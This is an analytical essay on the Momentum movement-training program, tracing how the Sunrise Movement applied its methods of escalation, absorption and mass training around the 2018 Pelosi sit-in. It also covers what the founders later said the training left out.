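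Engler helped organize a huge turnout for the immigrant rights marches of 2006, but two months later he and his colleagues couldn't bring even a thousand people into the streets, according to The Ecologist. Union and human rights leaders called the marches a flash in the pan because their organizations had gained no members or money. Saavedra disagreed, pointing to a rise of 15 to 20 percent in turnout at the next election and saying that about a quarter of Latino Republicans had left the party. Those changes may have been real, but the harsh immigration bill in Congress that provoked the marches could have moved the same voters without them.

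Momentum considered mass training the most important part of absorption. In a mass training, newcomers learn the movement's whole strategy and how to run a local team, whereas the short briefing before a sit-in mainly covers what will happen and how to behave. Unions often mentor newcomers one at a time instead, but an experienced organizer can mentor only a dozen or two dozen people.

Dani Moscovitch co-founded IfNotNow, a group of young American Jews that campaigns to end U.S. support for what it calls Israel's apartheid system. Moscovitch asks organizers to imagine 10 people at the office door after a successful protest, then 200, then thousands. According to Engler's *Need More People Power in Times of Crisis?*, Moscovitch finds that many organizers dread the larger crowds. Organizers can meet personally with each of 10 people but not with each of thousands.

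A training usually lasts a day or more, often in an unfamiliar place among strangers. Participants tell one another why they came, and many share stories they have never told before. Saavedra remembered undocumented students crying as they talked about relatives in detention. Trainers use this intensity to quickly build trust that would otherwise take months of meetings. At the end of each IfNotNow training, Moscovitch heard at least four or five people describe some sort of turning point. But people feel especially committed at the end of an emotional weekend, so what they say then is a poor guide to how many will still be active six months later.

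Engler also warned that a course can't teach everything. He cited a rule of thumb that people learn 70 percent of a skill by doing it, 20 percent from other people and 10 percent from formal teaching. The exact numbers are doubtful, but Moscovitch saw the problem at IfNotNow, where people left trainings with a vision for the next five years but no idea what to do next month. Her team responded by giving them helpers and specific jobs, such as running a phone bank or part of an upcoming protest.

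### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose 1,000 people give their email addresses after a protest makes the news, and one in ten of those who attend a training starts a local group. For simplicity, each new group holds only one public action, which brings in 50 more sign-ups, and the process repeats.

| Share of sign-ups who attend a training | People trained | New groups | Sign-ups from the new groups' actions | Total groups after three rounds |
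|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 5 | 250 | about 6 |
| 20% | 200 | 20 | 1,000 | 60 |
| 40% | 400 | 40 | 2,000 | 280 |

The same protest, with the same news coverage and number of sign-ups, can lead to different growth depending on how many of the people who signed up attend a training. If 5 percent attend, the event leaves a handful of groups and a mailing list of 950 people who never came. The list is useful for petitions and donations, but each round is a quarter of the size of the last, and the growth soon stops. If 20 percent attend, each round is as large as the last, and if 40 percent attend, each is twice as large.

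The turning point, at which each group leads on average to one more, depends on all three rates. The middle row is at that point because 50 sign-ups produce ten trainees, one of whom starts a group. If each action brought in only 25 sign-ups, 40 percent of those people would have to attend for the movement to keep going at the same rate.

Real movements would probably do worse than the bottom row. The most committed people come to the first training, and extra phone calls bring in less committed people. If only one in twenty trainees started a group at 40 percent attendance, the movement would get 20 new groups, the same number as at 20 percent attendance. Groups also break up, and a movement eventually runs out of people who agree with it.

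Training 400 people also takes a lot of trainers. At 40 people per session, the movement needs ten sessions. One team running two a month would need five months, and by then many people would have forgotten why they signed up. Ten local teams could run all ten in one weekend.

This is why Momentum taught groups to train trainers from the start. Ivan Marovic trained Otpor's first 150 people himself and none after that, according to The Ecologist. Those 150 taught others, and Saavedra put the eventual total at between 40,000 and 70,000. If each person trained one other person per round, eight or nine rounds would have been enough to reach that total. The wide range suggests nobody kept an exact count. The Englers write that by the time Otpor had 20,000 members, it was harder to find a free room than a qualified trainer.

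### Incubating a new group

All of this works better if a movement has a plan and some trainers before large numbers of people join. Founders prepare for this in a stage called frontloading, when they write down their decisions as the movement's "DNA", which every new local group then learns in training. They may work on it for years before their first public protest.

The team starts by deciding what it wants, working out who supports and opposes it, and identifying the institutions that keep things as they are. It then writes a story that explains the problem in ordinary language and tells people why they should join. Engler and Saavedra suggested testing this story in polls and focus groups, because a small team of activists can easily mistake its own opinions for everyone else's.

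The strategy outlines the next several years. It has one overall objective and is divided into phases, each containing campaigns made up of individual actions. Otpor, for example, aimed to remove Slobodan Milošević. It planned to begin with individual acts of resistance, then unite the opposition parties, contest an election and, if necessary, enforce the result with a general strike. It announced this plan at the beginning and more or less carried it out.

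The founders also decide how local teams will work and which principles everyone must accept. They are supposed to keep the principles few, because each one limits what members can do. Engler wanted nonviolence included from the first day because he thought it would be very hard to introduce once the police had attacked people and members were angry. He also thought a movement that became violent would lose its more cautious supporters. As he put it, "grandma is not going to participate."

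The team next designs a training course, teaches it to a first group and turns some of them into trainers, and only then should it launch. In practice, the order varies. IfNotNow, for example, began in the summer of 2014, when a group of activists delivered a letter asking Malcolm Hoenlein, a prominent American Jewish leader, to help stop the war in Gaza. He ignored them, as Nathan-Kazis recounts in *With “Fighting Factions,” IfNotNow Zeroes in on Mainstream Synagogues* (2026). The group built its movement over the following months and years.

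IfNotNow's training program shows how much work this takes. At first Moscovitch and a few other leaders ran the trainings, and she traveled for 20 to 25 days a month. After a training in Boston, she was so tired on the drive to New York that she crashed. She left the car and took a bus to the next training. Demand for the course kept growing without any increase in the number of people who could teach it.

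Her team then followed Otpor's example and wrote the course down so that others could teach it. A new trainer practiced one section three times in front of a volunteer coach. Local organizers had a schedule of tasks starting six to eight weeks before a training, and participants took on jobs such as keeping time or ordering dinner. The program eventually ran one- and two-day trainings in 14 cities with more than 300 volunteer leaders. Moscovitch did not attend an introductory training for two years, which left her time to develop senior coaches.

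The figures come from people who ran the program or helped found Momentum, and they don't show how many trainees stayed. They do suggest that the shortage of trainers was partly a design problem. Relying on the same few experts would have limited IfNotNow's growth no matter how much money it had for their travel.

### Why the DNA is fixed

Engler and Saavedra argued that rules nobody can change help a decentralized movement, because its local groups can act freely only if they already agree on the essentials. A local Otpor chapter that knew the strategy, the current phase and the rule against violence could plan its own protest and be fairly sure that it would help the movement. Without that shared knowledge, it would have to ask headquarters every time or risk embarrassing everyone who used the same name.

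Engler compared this to Wikipedia, where volunteers can write about almost anything without asking permission because they all follow the same detailed rules. He also admired Alcoholics Anonymous, which by his account spent six years developing its model with six groups before it spread across the country.

The Swedish Pirate Party, which campaigned on internet freedom and copyright, had an even simpler rule. According to The Ecologist, if three activists agreed something was good for the organization, they could do it in the party's name. People who disliked an idea could start a different project instead of trying to stop it. Montague includes this rule in his own version of the method.

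Anyone who rejects a group's DNA is free to leave and start another organization. Engler and Saavedra hoped that activists would create many groups with different DNA, so that the better designs would survive. But a group's survival can also depend on whether it has a generous donor or a famous founder, and on the year it launched.

Engler wanted the founders to defend the DNA after the launch and step in when members broke it, but not to govern the movement or approve its daily decisions. This role is awkward because nobody elected the founders, and many members may not know who they are. It is also unclear what happens if most members think the founders got the strategy wrong. Montague, who is sympathetic to the model, concluded that it had not resolved the conflict between autonomy and accountability.

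IfNotNow held a further training, a "strategy upgrade," in seven cities. At each one, 30 to 50 leaders discussed how their chapters were applying the strategy. Moscovitch thought it helped members move from single protests that expressed their anger to longer national campaigns. Training like this can correct local groups that have drifted from the plan, but it doesn't give their members a vote on the plan.

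### Movement ecology

Momentum did not expect one organization to do everything. Movement ecology is the view that groups with different ideas about social change are like species in a forest, in that they may compete, help one another or live off one another. It was the subject of Ayni's first Open Philanthropy grant.

The course plan in *What is Social Movement Ecology?* covers five approaches. Two are structure-based organizing and mass protest. A third is trying to change people personally, as many religious communities do, and a fourth is building institutions outside the existing system. The fifth, the "inside game," is working within government and other established institutions.

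Mass protest, lobbying and religious communities can each supply something the others lack. A mass protest can make a law politically possible, but the protesters may not know how to draft it or get it through a committee. A lobbyist may know how to do both but have no way to make legislators care. Religious communities can help people stay with a cause through years when nothing seems to happen.

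Ayni's main historical example is the Indian independence movement. Gandhi worked with a political party, the Indian National Congress, and with religious communities that housed full-time volunteers. He also had a program of social services and led mass campaigns of civil disobedience. In the American civil rights movement, Black churches, unions, established advocacy groups and the Johnson administration cooperated for a time with the people organizing protests in the South.

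Engler guessed that as much as 80 percent of the arguments inside movements came from disagreements about how change happens. For example, lobbyists complain that protesters frighten away politicians, while protesters complain that lobbyists settle for too little. The course asked participants to discuss how their organizations had hurt and could help each other. Ayni reported that an early version at Momentum led some participants to form a network and turn up at each other's protests.

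Movement ecology is more useful for starting such conversations than for explaining which movements win. Ayni drew its examples largely from movements that succeeded, and almost any large movement contains all five approaches if one looks hard enough. Some conflicts remain even after everyone understands them. If one group asks for a ban and another accepts a mild regulation, a politician can choose the regulation and claim to have satisfied the movement.

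### Where the ideas came from

Most of what Momentum taught was not new. The idea that rulers depend on cooperation came to Momentum mainly through Gene Sharp, an American scholar who studied Gandhi and published *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* in 1973. Sharp also listed 198 methods of nonviolent action, from vigils to student strikes, which trainees could use when planning protests.

The hybrid came from Otpor, as did most of the system of mass training. Otpor's leaders had been through an earlier student strike and had failed to keep people involved afterward. Engler learned their methods after a foundation offered his coalition money for training, on condition that its members attend a course taught by Serbian activists. They expected to be bored, but Engler came away thinking that he had received "the keys to the revolution."

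Momentum's emphasis on disruption came from Frances Fox Piven, whose ideas the Englers compare with Alinsky's in *This Is an Uprising*. Their book also gave trainees the term "whirlwind" and the argument that sacrifice can make disruption more acceptable. The storytelling in the trainings draws heavily on the work of Marshall Ganz, who taught storytelling to volunteers in Obama's 2008 campaign.

These sources differ on why protest works. Piven argues that a strike or riot works by stopping an institution from functioning. Momentum's trainees learned to value disruption mostly for its effect on the public. *Change Agent*, a critical essay on Sharp, finds the same emphasis among the American activists he influenced, who tend to rely more on symbolism and media attention than on disrupting production. A group could follow Momentum's method well and change many people's minds without withdrawing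 the cooperation that Sharp considered the source of power.

Otpor's circumstances also made its method easier to apply. Serbians already knew whom they wanted to remove, and an election gave them a deadline. When Milošević refused to accept the result, millions of people had the same grievance on the same day. American activists who took the course usually had to create such a moment or wait for one.

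## What did the Sunrise Movement take from Momentum?

The founders of the Sunrise Movement learned from Momentum to plan an organization carefully before launching it and to treat every protest as a chance to recruit. They took many of their other methods from election campaigns, especially Bernie Sanders's 2016 presidential run. Sunrise became famous for a sit-in at Nancy Pelosi's House office on November 13, 2018, about four years after Momentum's first trainings. It had about 20 local chapters, called hubs, before the sit-in and hundreds by the following spring. The founders give Momentum some of the credit for this growth, but Sunrise also had a famous ally and good timing.

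### Four years of preparation

Sunrise's twelve founders already had organizing experience when they came to Momentum. Varshini Prakash, later its executive director, helped organize the campaign that got the University of Massachusetts Amherst to divest from fossil fuels. In March 2014 she rallied several hundred young people with a bullhorn before they marched on the White House to oppose oil pipelines, according to The Nation's *Varshini Prakash of the Sunrise Movement on Climate Justice*. Police arrested nearly 400 of them. William Lawrence had built the Fossil Fuel Divestment Student Network, according to SJI Portal Project's *Organizer, Co-Founder of the Sunrise Movement*. Other founders came from large environmental organizations such as the Sierra Club and 350.org.

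In *Understanding Sunrise, Part 2*, two of Sunrise's founders, Jaye and Lawrence (2022), recall years of protests that demanded huge sacrifices and built little lasting strength. Many of the founders, including Prakash, attended the first Momentum trainings in New York in 2014 and 2015, according to *Mother Jones*. Occupy Wall Street and Black Lives Matter had already convinced them that mass protest could change what politicians talked about. Momentum offered a way to keep a movement going after the first six months.

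In late 2015 Prakash and Sara Blazevic, who knew each other from the divestment movement, gathered a few friends for meetings in Brooklyn and Philadelphia, according to The New Republic's *The Story Behind the Green New Deal’s Meteoric Rise*. They agreed that the existing climate organizations had not been ready for the Sanders campaign and soon decided to start a new one. In early 2016 the group began a year of planning, the stage Momentum called frontloading. Blazevic studied the 1963 protests in Birmingham, Alabama, and asked what it would take to create a similar uproar around a wildfire or a hurricane.

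The founders expected to pressure President Hillary Clinton. After Donald Trump won, they planned instead for 2021, when they thought Congress might next be willing to pass a climate law (Lawrence 2022, *Understanding Sunrise, Part 1*). *The Sunrise Movement's Hybrid Organizing* (Lasoff 2020), an undergraduate thesis drawing on interviews with two founders and three Los Angeles members, describes a plan with five yearly stages. Sunrise would launch in 2017, make climate change matter in the 2018 midterm elections, make the whole country feel the urgency in 2019, help elect a friendly government in 2020 and bring about mass noncooperation in 2021. The last stage called for 11 million participants, which was Momentum's target.

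Sunrise's 2017 launch attracted little notice. Over the next year the movement tried knocking on doors, giving talks in schools and building "Climate Legacy Time Capsules," which were meant to make people think about how history would judge them. Jaye and Lawrence concluded that the capsules were arguably more trouble than they were worth.

The sit-in came four years after the first training. The founders decided to start an organization roughly a year after that training, spent more than a year planning it, and then ran it for about a year and a half before most people had heard of it. Some of this delay had nothing to do with Momentum's method, since Prakash was still a college student in 2014 and the plan followed the election calendar. But the founders chose to spend that time planning, so they had already worked out their story and strategy when the crowds came.

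In October 2018, Sunrise had about 20 hubs and 200 active leaders. Someone judging Momentum by Sunrise's size then could reasonably have concluded that the training had not achieved much.

### What came from where

Jaye and Lawrence trace Sunrise's methods to Momentum, electoral organizing and distributed organizing.

Sunrise learned the cycle of escalation, absorption and mass training from Momentum. Some trainees shortened it to "Act, Recruit, Train." Sunrise put dramatic protest at the center of its strategy because Momentum taught that protest could make voters care more about an issue, and that politicians respond to whatever voters care about most. The founders expected most of their protests to go unnoticed, but Lawrence thought that if even one in 20 spread widely online, it would reach large new audiences. Momentum also encouraged the founders to postpone arguments about the details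 of their demands.

Sunrise wrote its own version of Momentum's "movement DNA", including eleven principles that every hub had to follow. One principle let any three members take action in Sunrise's name, very similar to a rule in the Swedish Pirate Party. Members in Los Angeles used it to start a podcast.

But the founders disagreed with Momentum's view that local groups needed no central coordination once they had learned the DNA. According to Lawrence and Jaye's *Understanding Sunrise*, the founders thought a movement needed a central team to raise money, coordinate trainings and adjust the strategy. They took on that job themselves.

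Sunrise also took the idea of shared houses for full-time volunteers from the Momentum community, which had borrowed it from older movements, including the Catholic Worker movement, civil rights workers in Mississippi in 1964 and Cesar Chavez's farm workers' union. Volunteers got food, a bed and a small stipend, so Sunrise could support more people on the same budget than if it had paid salaries. In 2018, more than 70 young adults spent three or six months in eight houses in five swing states through a program called Sunrise Semester. Lawrence searched hundreds of Facebook groups and message boards to find recruits for the first fellowship.

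Much of these volunteers' daily work came from electoral organizing. They knocked on doors, registered voters and campaigned for candidates who supported strong climate policies. Momentum said little about elections in its early years and tended to avoid them. Blazevic told Lasoff that Momentum's theory assumed a government like Obama's, which would respond to public pressure. After Trump's victory there was no such government, so Sunrise decided to help elect one.

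Another reason the founders worked on elections was that they had noticed protest groups often end up talking mainly to other activists. Door-knocking made volunteers meet people who would never come to a protest. Elections also had the public's attention, which a young organization could use to find members. Nineteen of the 30 candidates Sunrise endorsed in 2018 won, according to Mobilisation Lab, but a group with a few dozen full-time volunteers probably didn't decide many of those races.

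In distributed organizing, a central team plans the work and large numbers of volunteers carry it out, usually starting online. MoveOn and similar groups developed the method in the 2000s, and the 2016 Sanders campaign took it much further. *Rules for Revolutionaries*, by Becky Bond and Zack Exley, describes how the campaign did this. Momentum's trainees read it eagerly because it gave practical advice on absorbing and training large numbers of people. This tradition was the source of Sunrise's online phone banks, its ready-made guides for local protests, and its mass calls, on which organizers asked everyone listening to commit to a specific action.

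Sunrise arrived at birddogging, the activist term for confronting politicians on camera, by trial and error, and the tactic doesn't clearly come from any of these sources. In 2017 Lawrence challenged Representative Tim Walberg of Michigan, who had taken more than $200,000 from fossil fuel interests. Less than a year later Rose Strauss, an 18-year-old in Sunrise Semester, questioned Scott Wagner, the Republican candidate for governor of Pennsylvania, who had blamed climate change on human body heat. Their exchange got her into *The New York Times*. Birddogging needed only a few people with phones and very little training. It suited Momentum's cycle because a good video attracted recruits, who could make more videos, and Sunrise's online network helped each video spread.

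The founders' accounts of these influences are partly inconsistent. In 2020 Lawrence told Lasoff that the fellowship had been a structural part of Sunrise's model. Two years later he and Jaye described it as an election-year program and denied that Sunrise had ever really combined mass protest with structure-based organizing. The division into three sources is therefore approximate, and a practice could come from more than one. For example, Sunrise Semester placed election workers in the kind of houses the founders had learned about through Momentum.

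### The sit-in

On the evening of November 12, 2018, six days after winning seats in Congress, Rashida Tlaib and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez visited more than a hundred young Sunrise activists at an Episcopal church in Washington (Marantz, 2022). Sunrise was about a year and a half old, and almost nobody outside the climate movement had heard of it.

The next day the activists, most of them from Sunrise Semester, filed into Pelosi's office. They carried envelopes with "Dear Democrats" written on one side and "What Is Your Plan?" on the other. The envelopes contained pictures of people and places they feared climate change would destroy. A teenager from northern California described ash falling from the sky at her school. The protesters wanted Democratic leaders to back a Green New Deal, a large program of public investment that would replace fossil fuels quickly and create jobs.

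Pelosi, who led the House Democrats, had already promised to bring back a special committee on climate change (Associated Press, 2018). Sunrise wanted much more and compared her offer to taking a squirt gun to a wildfire, Common Dreams reported. The protesters argued that their requests were achievable, and E&E News' *51 arrested for protesting Pelosi. Here's what they want* suggested that this argument might trouble Democratic leaders more than the noise or the arrests.

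Good Morning America reported that Ocasio-Cortez spoke to the group and left before the police arrested 51 people. The Hill's *Ocasio-Cortez joins climate change sit-in at Pelosi’s office* put the number of participants at 150, most other reports said about 200, and Lawrence later remembered about 250.

The sit-in followed Momentum's advice closely. The demand was large and easy to understand, and the protesters showed they were serious by risking arrest. They also targeted politicians who said they agreed with them about climate change, so Democrats had to decide how much they were willing to do about it. But several months of living and working together, mostly on elections, had made the sit-in possible.

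### What Sunrise did with the attention

Prakash told Mother Jones that 5,000 articles about climate change appeared in the two days after the sit-in. Sunrise held a mass call on the second day, and 400 people joined to find out what the group was. A week after the sit-in, supporters were protesting at congressional offices around the country.

| Time | What happened | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Before the sit-in | Sunrise's hubs | About 20 to 25 |
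| November 13, 2018 | Sit-in at Pelosi's office | About 200 people |
| November 15 | First mass call | 400 people |
| A week after the sit-in | Protests at local congressional offices | Between 100 and 150 protests |
| Three weeks after the sit-in | Sunrise's hubs | More than 100 |
| December 10 | Second round of sit-ins in Washington | 1,500 people |
| Spring 2019 | Sunrise's hubs | Hundreds |
| Late 2019 | Hubs and members, as Sunrise counted them | 200 hubs and 15,000 members |

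Momentum's founders had designed absorption for weeks like these. Sunrise's first call drew 400 newcomers, the same number of students Saavedra had once been unable to contact again. But Sunrise knew how to reach its newcomers and had a protest ready for them to join.

Blazevic told Lasoff that Sunrise would usually ask people everywhere to call their representatives about the Green New Deal and, if that went well, ask them to start a hub. New hubs got online training, coaching and a list of suggested roles. In Los Angeles, organizers at first met every newcomer individually. When too many people signed up, they switched to group welcome calls to explain the hub's teams.

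Sunrise also gave keen recruits responsibility soon after they joined, much as Momentum recommended. Ina Morton had been a member for about a month when the Los Angeles hub asked her to scout, plan and lead a protest at Aliso Canyon, the site of a huge natural gas leak in 2015. She was astonished, since she had been to perhaps two meetings. Sunrise's national trainers had already taught some members of her hub, who then trained her, so the hub did not have to wait for a national trainer to visit.

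On December 10 Sunrise held a second, larger round of protests in Washington. Activists visited Democratic offices throughout Congress, and police arrested nearly 150 of them, according to the Environmental Law Institute's *This Is How the Light Gets In* (2018). Those who planned to risk arrest had attended a training the day before. Ten more Democrats pledged to support a committee on the Green New Deal. Sunrise had completed a cycle, from one escalation to a larger one, in less than four weeks.

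Sunrise did this with about a dozen paid staff, before most of the donations that followed its success had arrived. Money may have helped it keep growing in 2019, but it can't explain much of the growth in those first weeks.

Fame doesn't explain it either, since more than 80 percent of Americans had still heard "nothing at all" about the Green New Deal in December 2018, according to Mobilisation Lab. A few hundred people on a call were enough to start dozens of hubs if many of them were already worried about the climate and ready to organize. Lawrence had counted on this from the beginning. Sunrise's founders knew plenty of young people who were terrified of climate change and assumed there were many more.

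The growth figures come almost entirely from Sunrise and its founders, and they are better evidence of how many people joined than of how many stayed. After members in Kentucky protested against Senator Mitch McConnell in 2019, for example, 1,000 people joined a call and 700 of them agreed to visit a congressional office near home, though fewer may have gone. If Sunrise did have hundreds of hubs by spring 2019 and still claimed 200 that autumn, most of that year's growth came in the first few months.

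Absorption also needed more work than the first weeks suggested. Sunrise found that its online actions brought people in but did not help them start chapters, according to Commons Library. It responded with Strike Circles, a program based on evangelical churches' small groups. Each circle got agendas for six meetings, short videos and a coach to help it plan a local climate strike. Sunrise launched 600 circles and turned more than 300 into hubs. It took the design from neither Momentum nor the Sanders campaign, so it was still improving on what its founders had learned.

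### Would Sunrise have grown without Momentum?

Prakash thinks the sit-in would have turned out very differently without the training. She imagines the group celebrating its news coverage and going home, without asking how to bring in the thousands of people who had just heard of it. In Sierra Club's *Varshini Prakash Has a Blueprint for Change* (2019), she described using big moments to build local organizing that "won't peter out." Jaye and Lawrence also credit Momentum with the response to the sit-in, but give equal credit to distributed organizing. Lawrence ranks Momentum second among the influences on Sunrise's strategy, after the youth climate movement in which he and the others had grown up.

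Ocasio-Cortez may have mattered more than any of these. Mother Jones's reporter thought the sit-in could have been forgotten within a day without her visit. She had become famous that summer by defeating a senior Democrat in a primary, and journalists followed whatever she did. Her visit was not simply luck, because Sunrise had endorsed her in that primary when few people expected her to win. Lawrence and Jaye say the shared houses gave Sunrise the political credibility to form an alliance with her.

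Momentum also had ties to her allies. Justice Democrats, a group that veterans of the Sanders campaign started to elect progressives, launched her first campaign for Congress and joined the sit-in. Many strategists in both Justice Democrats and Sunrise were active in the Momentum community, according to Resilience's *3 Ways Sunrise Movement and Justice Democrats are Changing what is Winnable* (2019). Its writer, Lissy Romanow, was Momentum's executive director at the time and had an interest in saying so. If she is right, Sunrise's founders may have benefited from the people they met through Momentum as well as from what it taught them.

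The sit-in was well timed. Democrats had just won the House, so their leaders could create a climate committee for the first time in years. A recent United Nations climate report had called for very fast cuts in emissions, and the protesters said their demands were in line with it. Victoria Fernandez, one of Sunrise's founders, cited the "12 years" deadline that activists took from the report. Wildfires were burning in California, Pelosi's home state, on the day of the sit-in. These events help explain why reporters paid attention, but not why Sunrise in particular grew, since every other climate group could use them too.

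The founders' experience is a better rival explanation. Before they started Sunrise, they had run campaigns for years and knew other young activists across the country. But many people in the climate movement had similar experience, and the founders thought their earlier protests had not built anything lasting. Experience probably made the training more useful to them, since they already knew which problems they wanted it to solve.

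The Sanders campaign's influence is the hardest to separate from Momentum's. The campaign showed the founders that a left-wing candidate could excite millions of people, and gave them the methods they used to handle a sudden rush of volunteers. A team that had never heard of Momentum could have read *Rules for Revolutionaries*, held a mass call two days after a protest and asked everyone on it to do something the following week. The team would have lacked Momentum's theory of why this worked, but might have recruited just as many people.

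IfNotNow and the immigrant rights group Cosecha also used Momentum's methods and were active in 2018, but neither caught the public's imagination as Sunrise did. The New Republic suggested that Sunrise was better at theater and storytelling, with its story of young people fighting for their lives against fossil fuel companies and the politicians who took their money. The other two groups also worked on different issues and had no ally as prominent as Ocasio-Cortez. This rough comparison suggests that Momentum's training was not enough by itself to produce a breakthrough, but it doesn't show whether Sunrise could have succeeded without it.

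One case can't settle that question, because most of the possible causes were present together. The founders also chose to attend Momentum, and people who spend their weekends on a course about mass movements are unusually likely to try to start one. The founders told their story afterward, partly in words Momentum had taught them, which makes it easy to credit the course with ideas they might have worked out themselves. A better test would take founding teams with similar experience and publicity, only some of which had taken the course, and compare how many of the people who contacted each team became active members.

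Without Momentum, the same friends would probably still have started a climate organization. They were unhappy with the existing ones, and the Sanders campaign had given them a model and a sense of urgency. It is less likely that they would have had 200 people ready for Pelosi's office in November 2018. Lawrence and Jaye are sure that they could not have done it without the shared houses. The founders could have learned about such houses from the history of the farm workers or the civil rights movement, but they learned about them from Momentum.

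## What did the training leave out?

Momentum taught Sunrise's founders how to attract a crowd and train it quickly. It taught them much less about how to keep a local group going after the excitement passed, or how thousands of volunteers and a national office should make decisions together. Two of the founders, Dyanna Jaye and William Lawrence, wrote the fullest criticism of the training in 2022, after both had resigned from Sunrise's leadership. They blame themselves at least as much as Momentum, which makes their criticism more believable, but they wrote it soon after their own plan had failed.

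### A hybrid without instructions

Momentum's trainings described both structure-based organizing and mass protest, but Jaye and Lawrence say trainees never got a step-by-step plan for combining them in the United States. The main example was Otpor, which was trying to bring down a dictator. Trainees had to work out an American version themselves, and most of those who tried knew more about protests than about unions or community groups. Paul Engler and Carlos Saavedra had experience with both, but their course never covered structure-based methods in depth.

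The closest the training came to a plan was the cycle of momentum, or "Act, Recruit, Train." A group can repeat this for years without doing any structure-based organizing, so Jaye and Lawrence think the cycle belongs entirely to the mass protest tradition. The online version of Momentum's own guide supports them, since its chapter on what the hybrid looks like in action, *Doing the work*, is about the cycle.

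Sunrise's hubs were local organizations with leaders, but they weren't structure-based, because a hub consisted of whoever had turned up. Structure-based organizers start with a particular group of people, such as the nurses in one hospital, and try to win over most of them, including those who would never come to a protest.

### Three missing methods

Jaye and Lawrence name three methods they associate with Jane McAlevey, a union organizer and scholar who died in 2024. She set out her approach in several books, including *No Shortcuts* (2016).

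One skill the training left out is power analysis, in which an organizer works out who can grant a demand, what they would lose by refusing and who has influence over them. McAlevey also wanted organizers to study the power of ordinary people, for example by finding out which workers belong to the same church as a city council member. Momentum's pillars of support are a rough power analysis of a whole government, but a hub that wants free buses needs to know which council members could change their votes and whom they listen to.

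The training also left out how to find the people whom others already follow, whom McAlevey called organic leaders. An organizer can ask workers whom they go to with a problem. The same few names tend to come up, often those of people who are uninterested in the union or oppose it. McAlevey thought organizers should work hardest on winning them over, because their coworkers would follow. Sunrise usually gave responsibility to its keenest newcomers. That filled jobs quickly, but an eager volunteer may have no followers.

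Structure tests show whether the organizing has worked. The organizer asks everyone in the group to do something small and visible, such as signing a public petition or wearing a sticker on the same day, and counts how many do it in each department. If few people on the night shift take part, the organizer probably hasn't found its real leaders. In later tests, the organizer asks people to do more. Chicago's teachers, one of McAlevey's main examples, needed 75 percent of all union members to vote yes before they could strike in 2012. Their union held a practice vote first, and about 90 percent of members voted to strike in the real one.

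A test like this measures support against a known total. If 200 students walk out of a school of 2,000, the organizer knows that nine in ten stayed inside. Organizers can learn very little about how much support they have from a rally of 200 people in a large city.

McAlevey's methods are hardest to use outside a workplace, where Sunrise needed them. A union can get a list of the people who work in a building, but people who worry about climate change don't share an employer. A hub would have to choose a school or a neighborhood and try to organize most of it. That takes time, and Sunrise's founders wanted a federal climate law within five years. With McAlevey's methods they might have built fewer, stronger hubs, but they might also have missed their chance to win that law.

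### Who joined, and what they did

Sunrise's founders hoped that knocking on doors in young, working-class neighborhoods would help them reach people outside their own circles, which were mostly white and middle class. Canvassers can find supporters and get them to vote, but a campaign normally ends on election day, which is when a community organizer would ask those supporters to form a committee.

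The national staff tried to fix the problem by coaching groups of neighboring hubs in local organizing and starting programs for high schools, colleges, historically Black colleges and Latino members. These efforts made the national leadership and some hubs more diverse, but many other hubs remained small groups of mostly white, college-educated people. Sunrise was still working on this in 2023, when a member who had joined four years earlier reported its lessons in *Building a Multi-Racial, Cross-Class Youth Movement* (Powell, 2023).

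Lawrence writes that Sunrise's national office sometimes controlled too tightly what hubs and spokespeople said. Members of color in particular felt that the mostly white staff gave them little help in speaking to their own communities. Other obstacles came from outside Sunrise. KQED reported that Black and Brown students in a Sunrise training program had the most trouble starting hubs, because principals were suspicious of them or their school districts had little money.

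By late 2019 some hubs were also tired of pressuring the same member of Congress again and again, and wanted to campaign for a Green New Deal in their own city or state. New members enjoyed the national days of action, but people found them more repetitive the longer they stayed.

At a meeting by Lake Michigan that August, Sunrise's leaders had discussed starting a wave of local campaigns, which would have given hubs something to win and taught members to plan a strategy. After what Jaye and Lawrence call "some agonizing," the leaders stayed with the federal campaign. Momentum had not taught them how to run local campaigns, but they knew by then that Sunrise needed them.

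### Leaders, staff and volunteers

When volunteers at early Sunrise trainings asked how the movement made decisions, the trainer would answer that hubs were fully autonomous and could choose whether to join national campaigns. Lawrence and Jaye admit that this left out the most important part. A steering committee of about ten people, seven of them founders, ran the national organization, including its fundraising, election programs and what it told the press. They didn't talk about this much because activists on the left distrust hierarchy, and they worried that the committee wouldn't stand up to scrutiny.

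Sunrise's founders had rejected Momentum's idea that local groups could do without a center, but their trainers kept describing the movement in Momentum's terms. Volunteers who stayed long enough learned who held power in the movement and asked for a share of it.

The shared houses caused another conflict. Living on a small stipend was much harder for fellows with no savings or family money, although Sunrise offered some extra help, including a fund for student debt. After donations rose in late 2018, Sunrise hired more staff on proper salaries, and some of them did nearly the same work as the fellows. Sunrise ran two more fellowship programs in 2019. The first fellows had thought of themselves as volunteers making a sacrifice, but by the last program fellows felt exploited, and it closed the houses.

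Sunrise replaced the fellows with paid staff, whose number grew from about a dozen in 2018 to more than 50 in 2019 and more than 100 in 2020. Managing them was difficult, so Sunrise's leaders took classes from the Management Center, a consulting firm for nonprofits. The staff formed a union, which Sunrise recognized in December 2020, and won protections against discrimination and better time off. But leaders and staff spent a lot of time negotiating with each other, and the volunteers who ran the hubs had no formal part in the negotiations.

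Sunrise's leaders, staff and volunteers had developed different interests. Staff resented the leaders, and volunteers resented the whole national office. The leaders set up committees to study the complaints but rejected every proposal that would have given members authority over the leadership. They feared that a vote would lead to chaos while they still had a chance of getting a federal law passed.

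Lawrence and Jaye now think members should have had the final say, by electing leaders or holding a regular congress to settle strategy. They call this a hypothesis. If members had had a vote in 2019, they might have chosen the local campaigns that the leaders rejected, and more of them might have stayed. They might also have split into factions, as members of democratic organizations often do.

### The plan for 2020

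Sunrise's plan for 2020 was "Organize, Vote, Strike." Members would hold disruptive climate strikes on Earth Day in April, turn out huge numbers of young voters in November, and then stage the largest youth strike yet. The plan was ambitious but not absurd, since Sunrise could get hundreds and sometimes thousands of people onto a call with a day's notice, or organize hundreds of rallies in three weeks.

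Bernie Sanders, whom Sunrise had endorsed, won the Nevada caucus in February. By the end of March he had almost no chance of the nomination, and the pandemic had made mass protest impossible. Sunrise had no other plan. Its volunteers made millions of calls for congressional candidates, including Jamaal Bowman, Cori Bush and Ed Markey, who all won. Its director, Varshini Prakash, also helped get more of the Green New Deal into Joe Biden's platform. But the national campaign never again had one shared goal. Some hubs turned to local climate campaigns or pandemic relief, and others dissolved.

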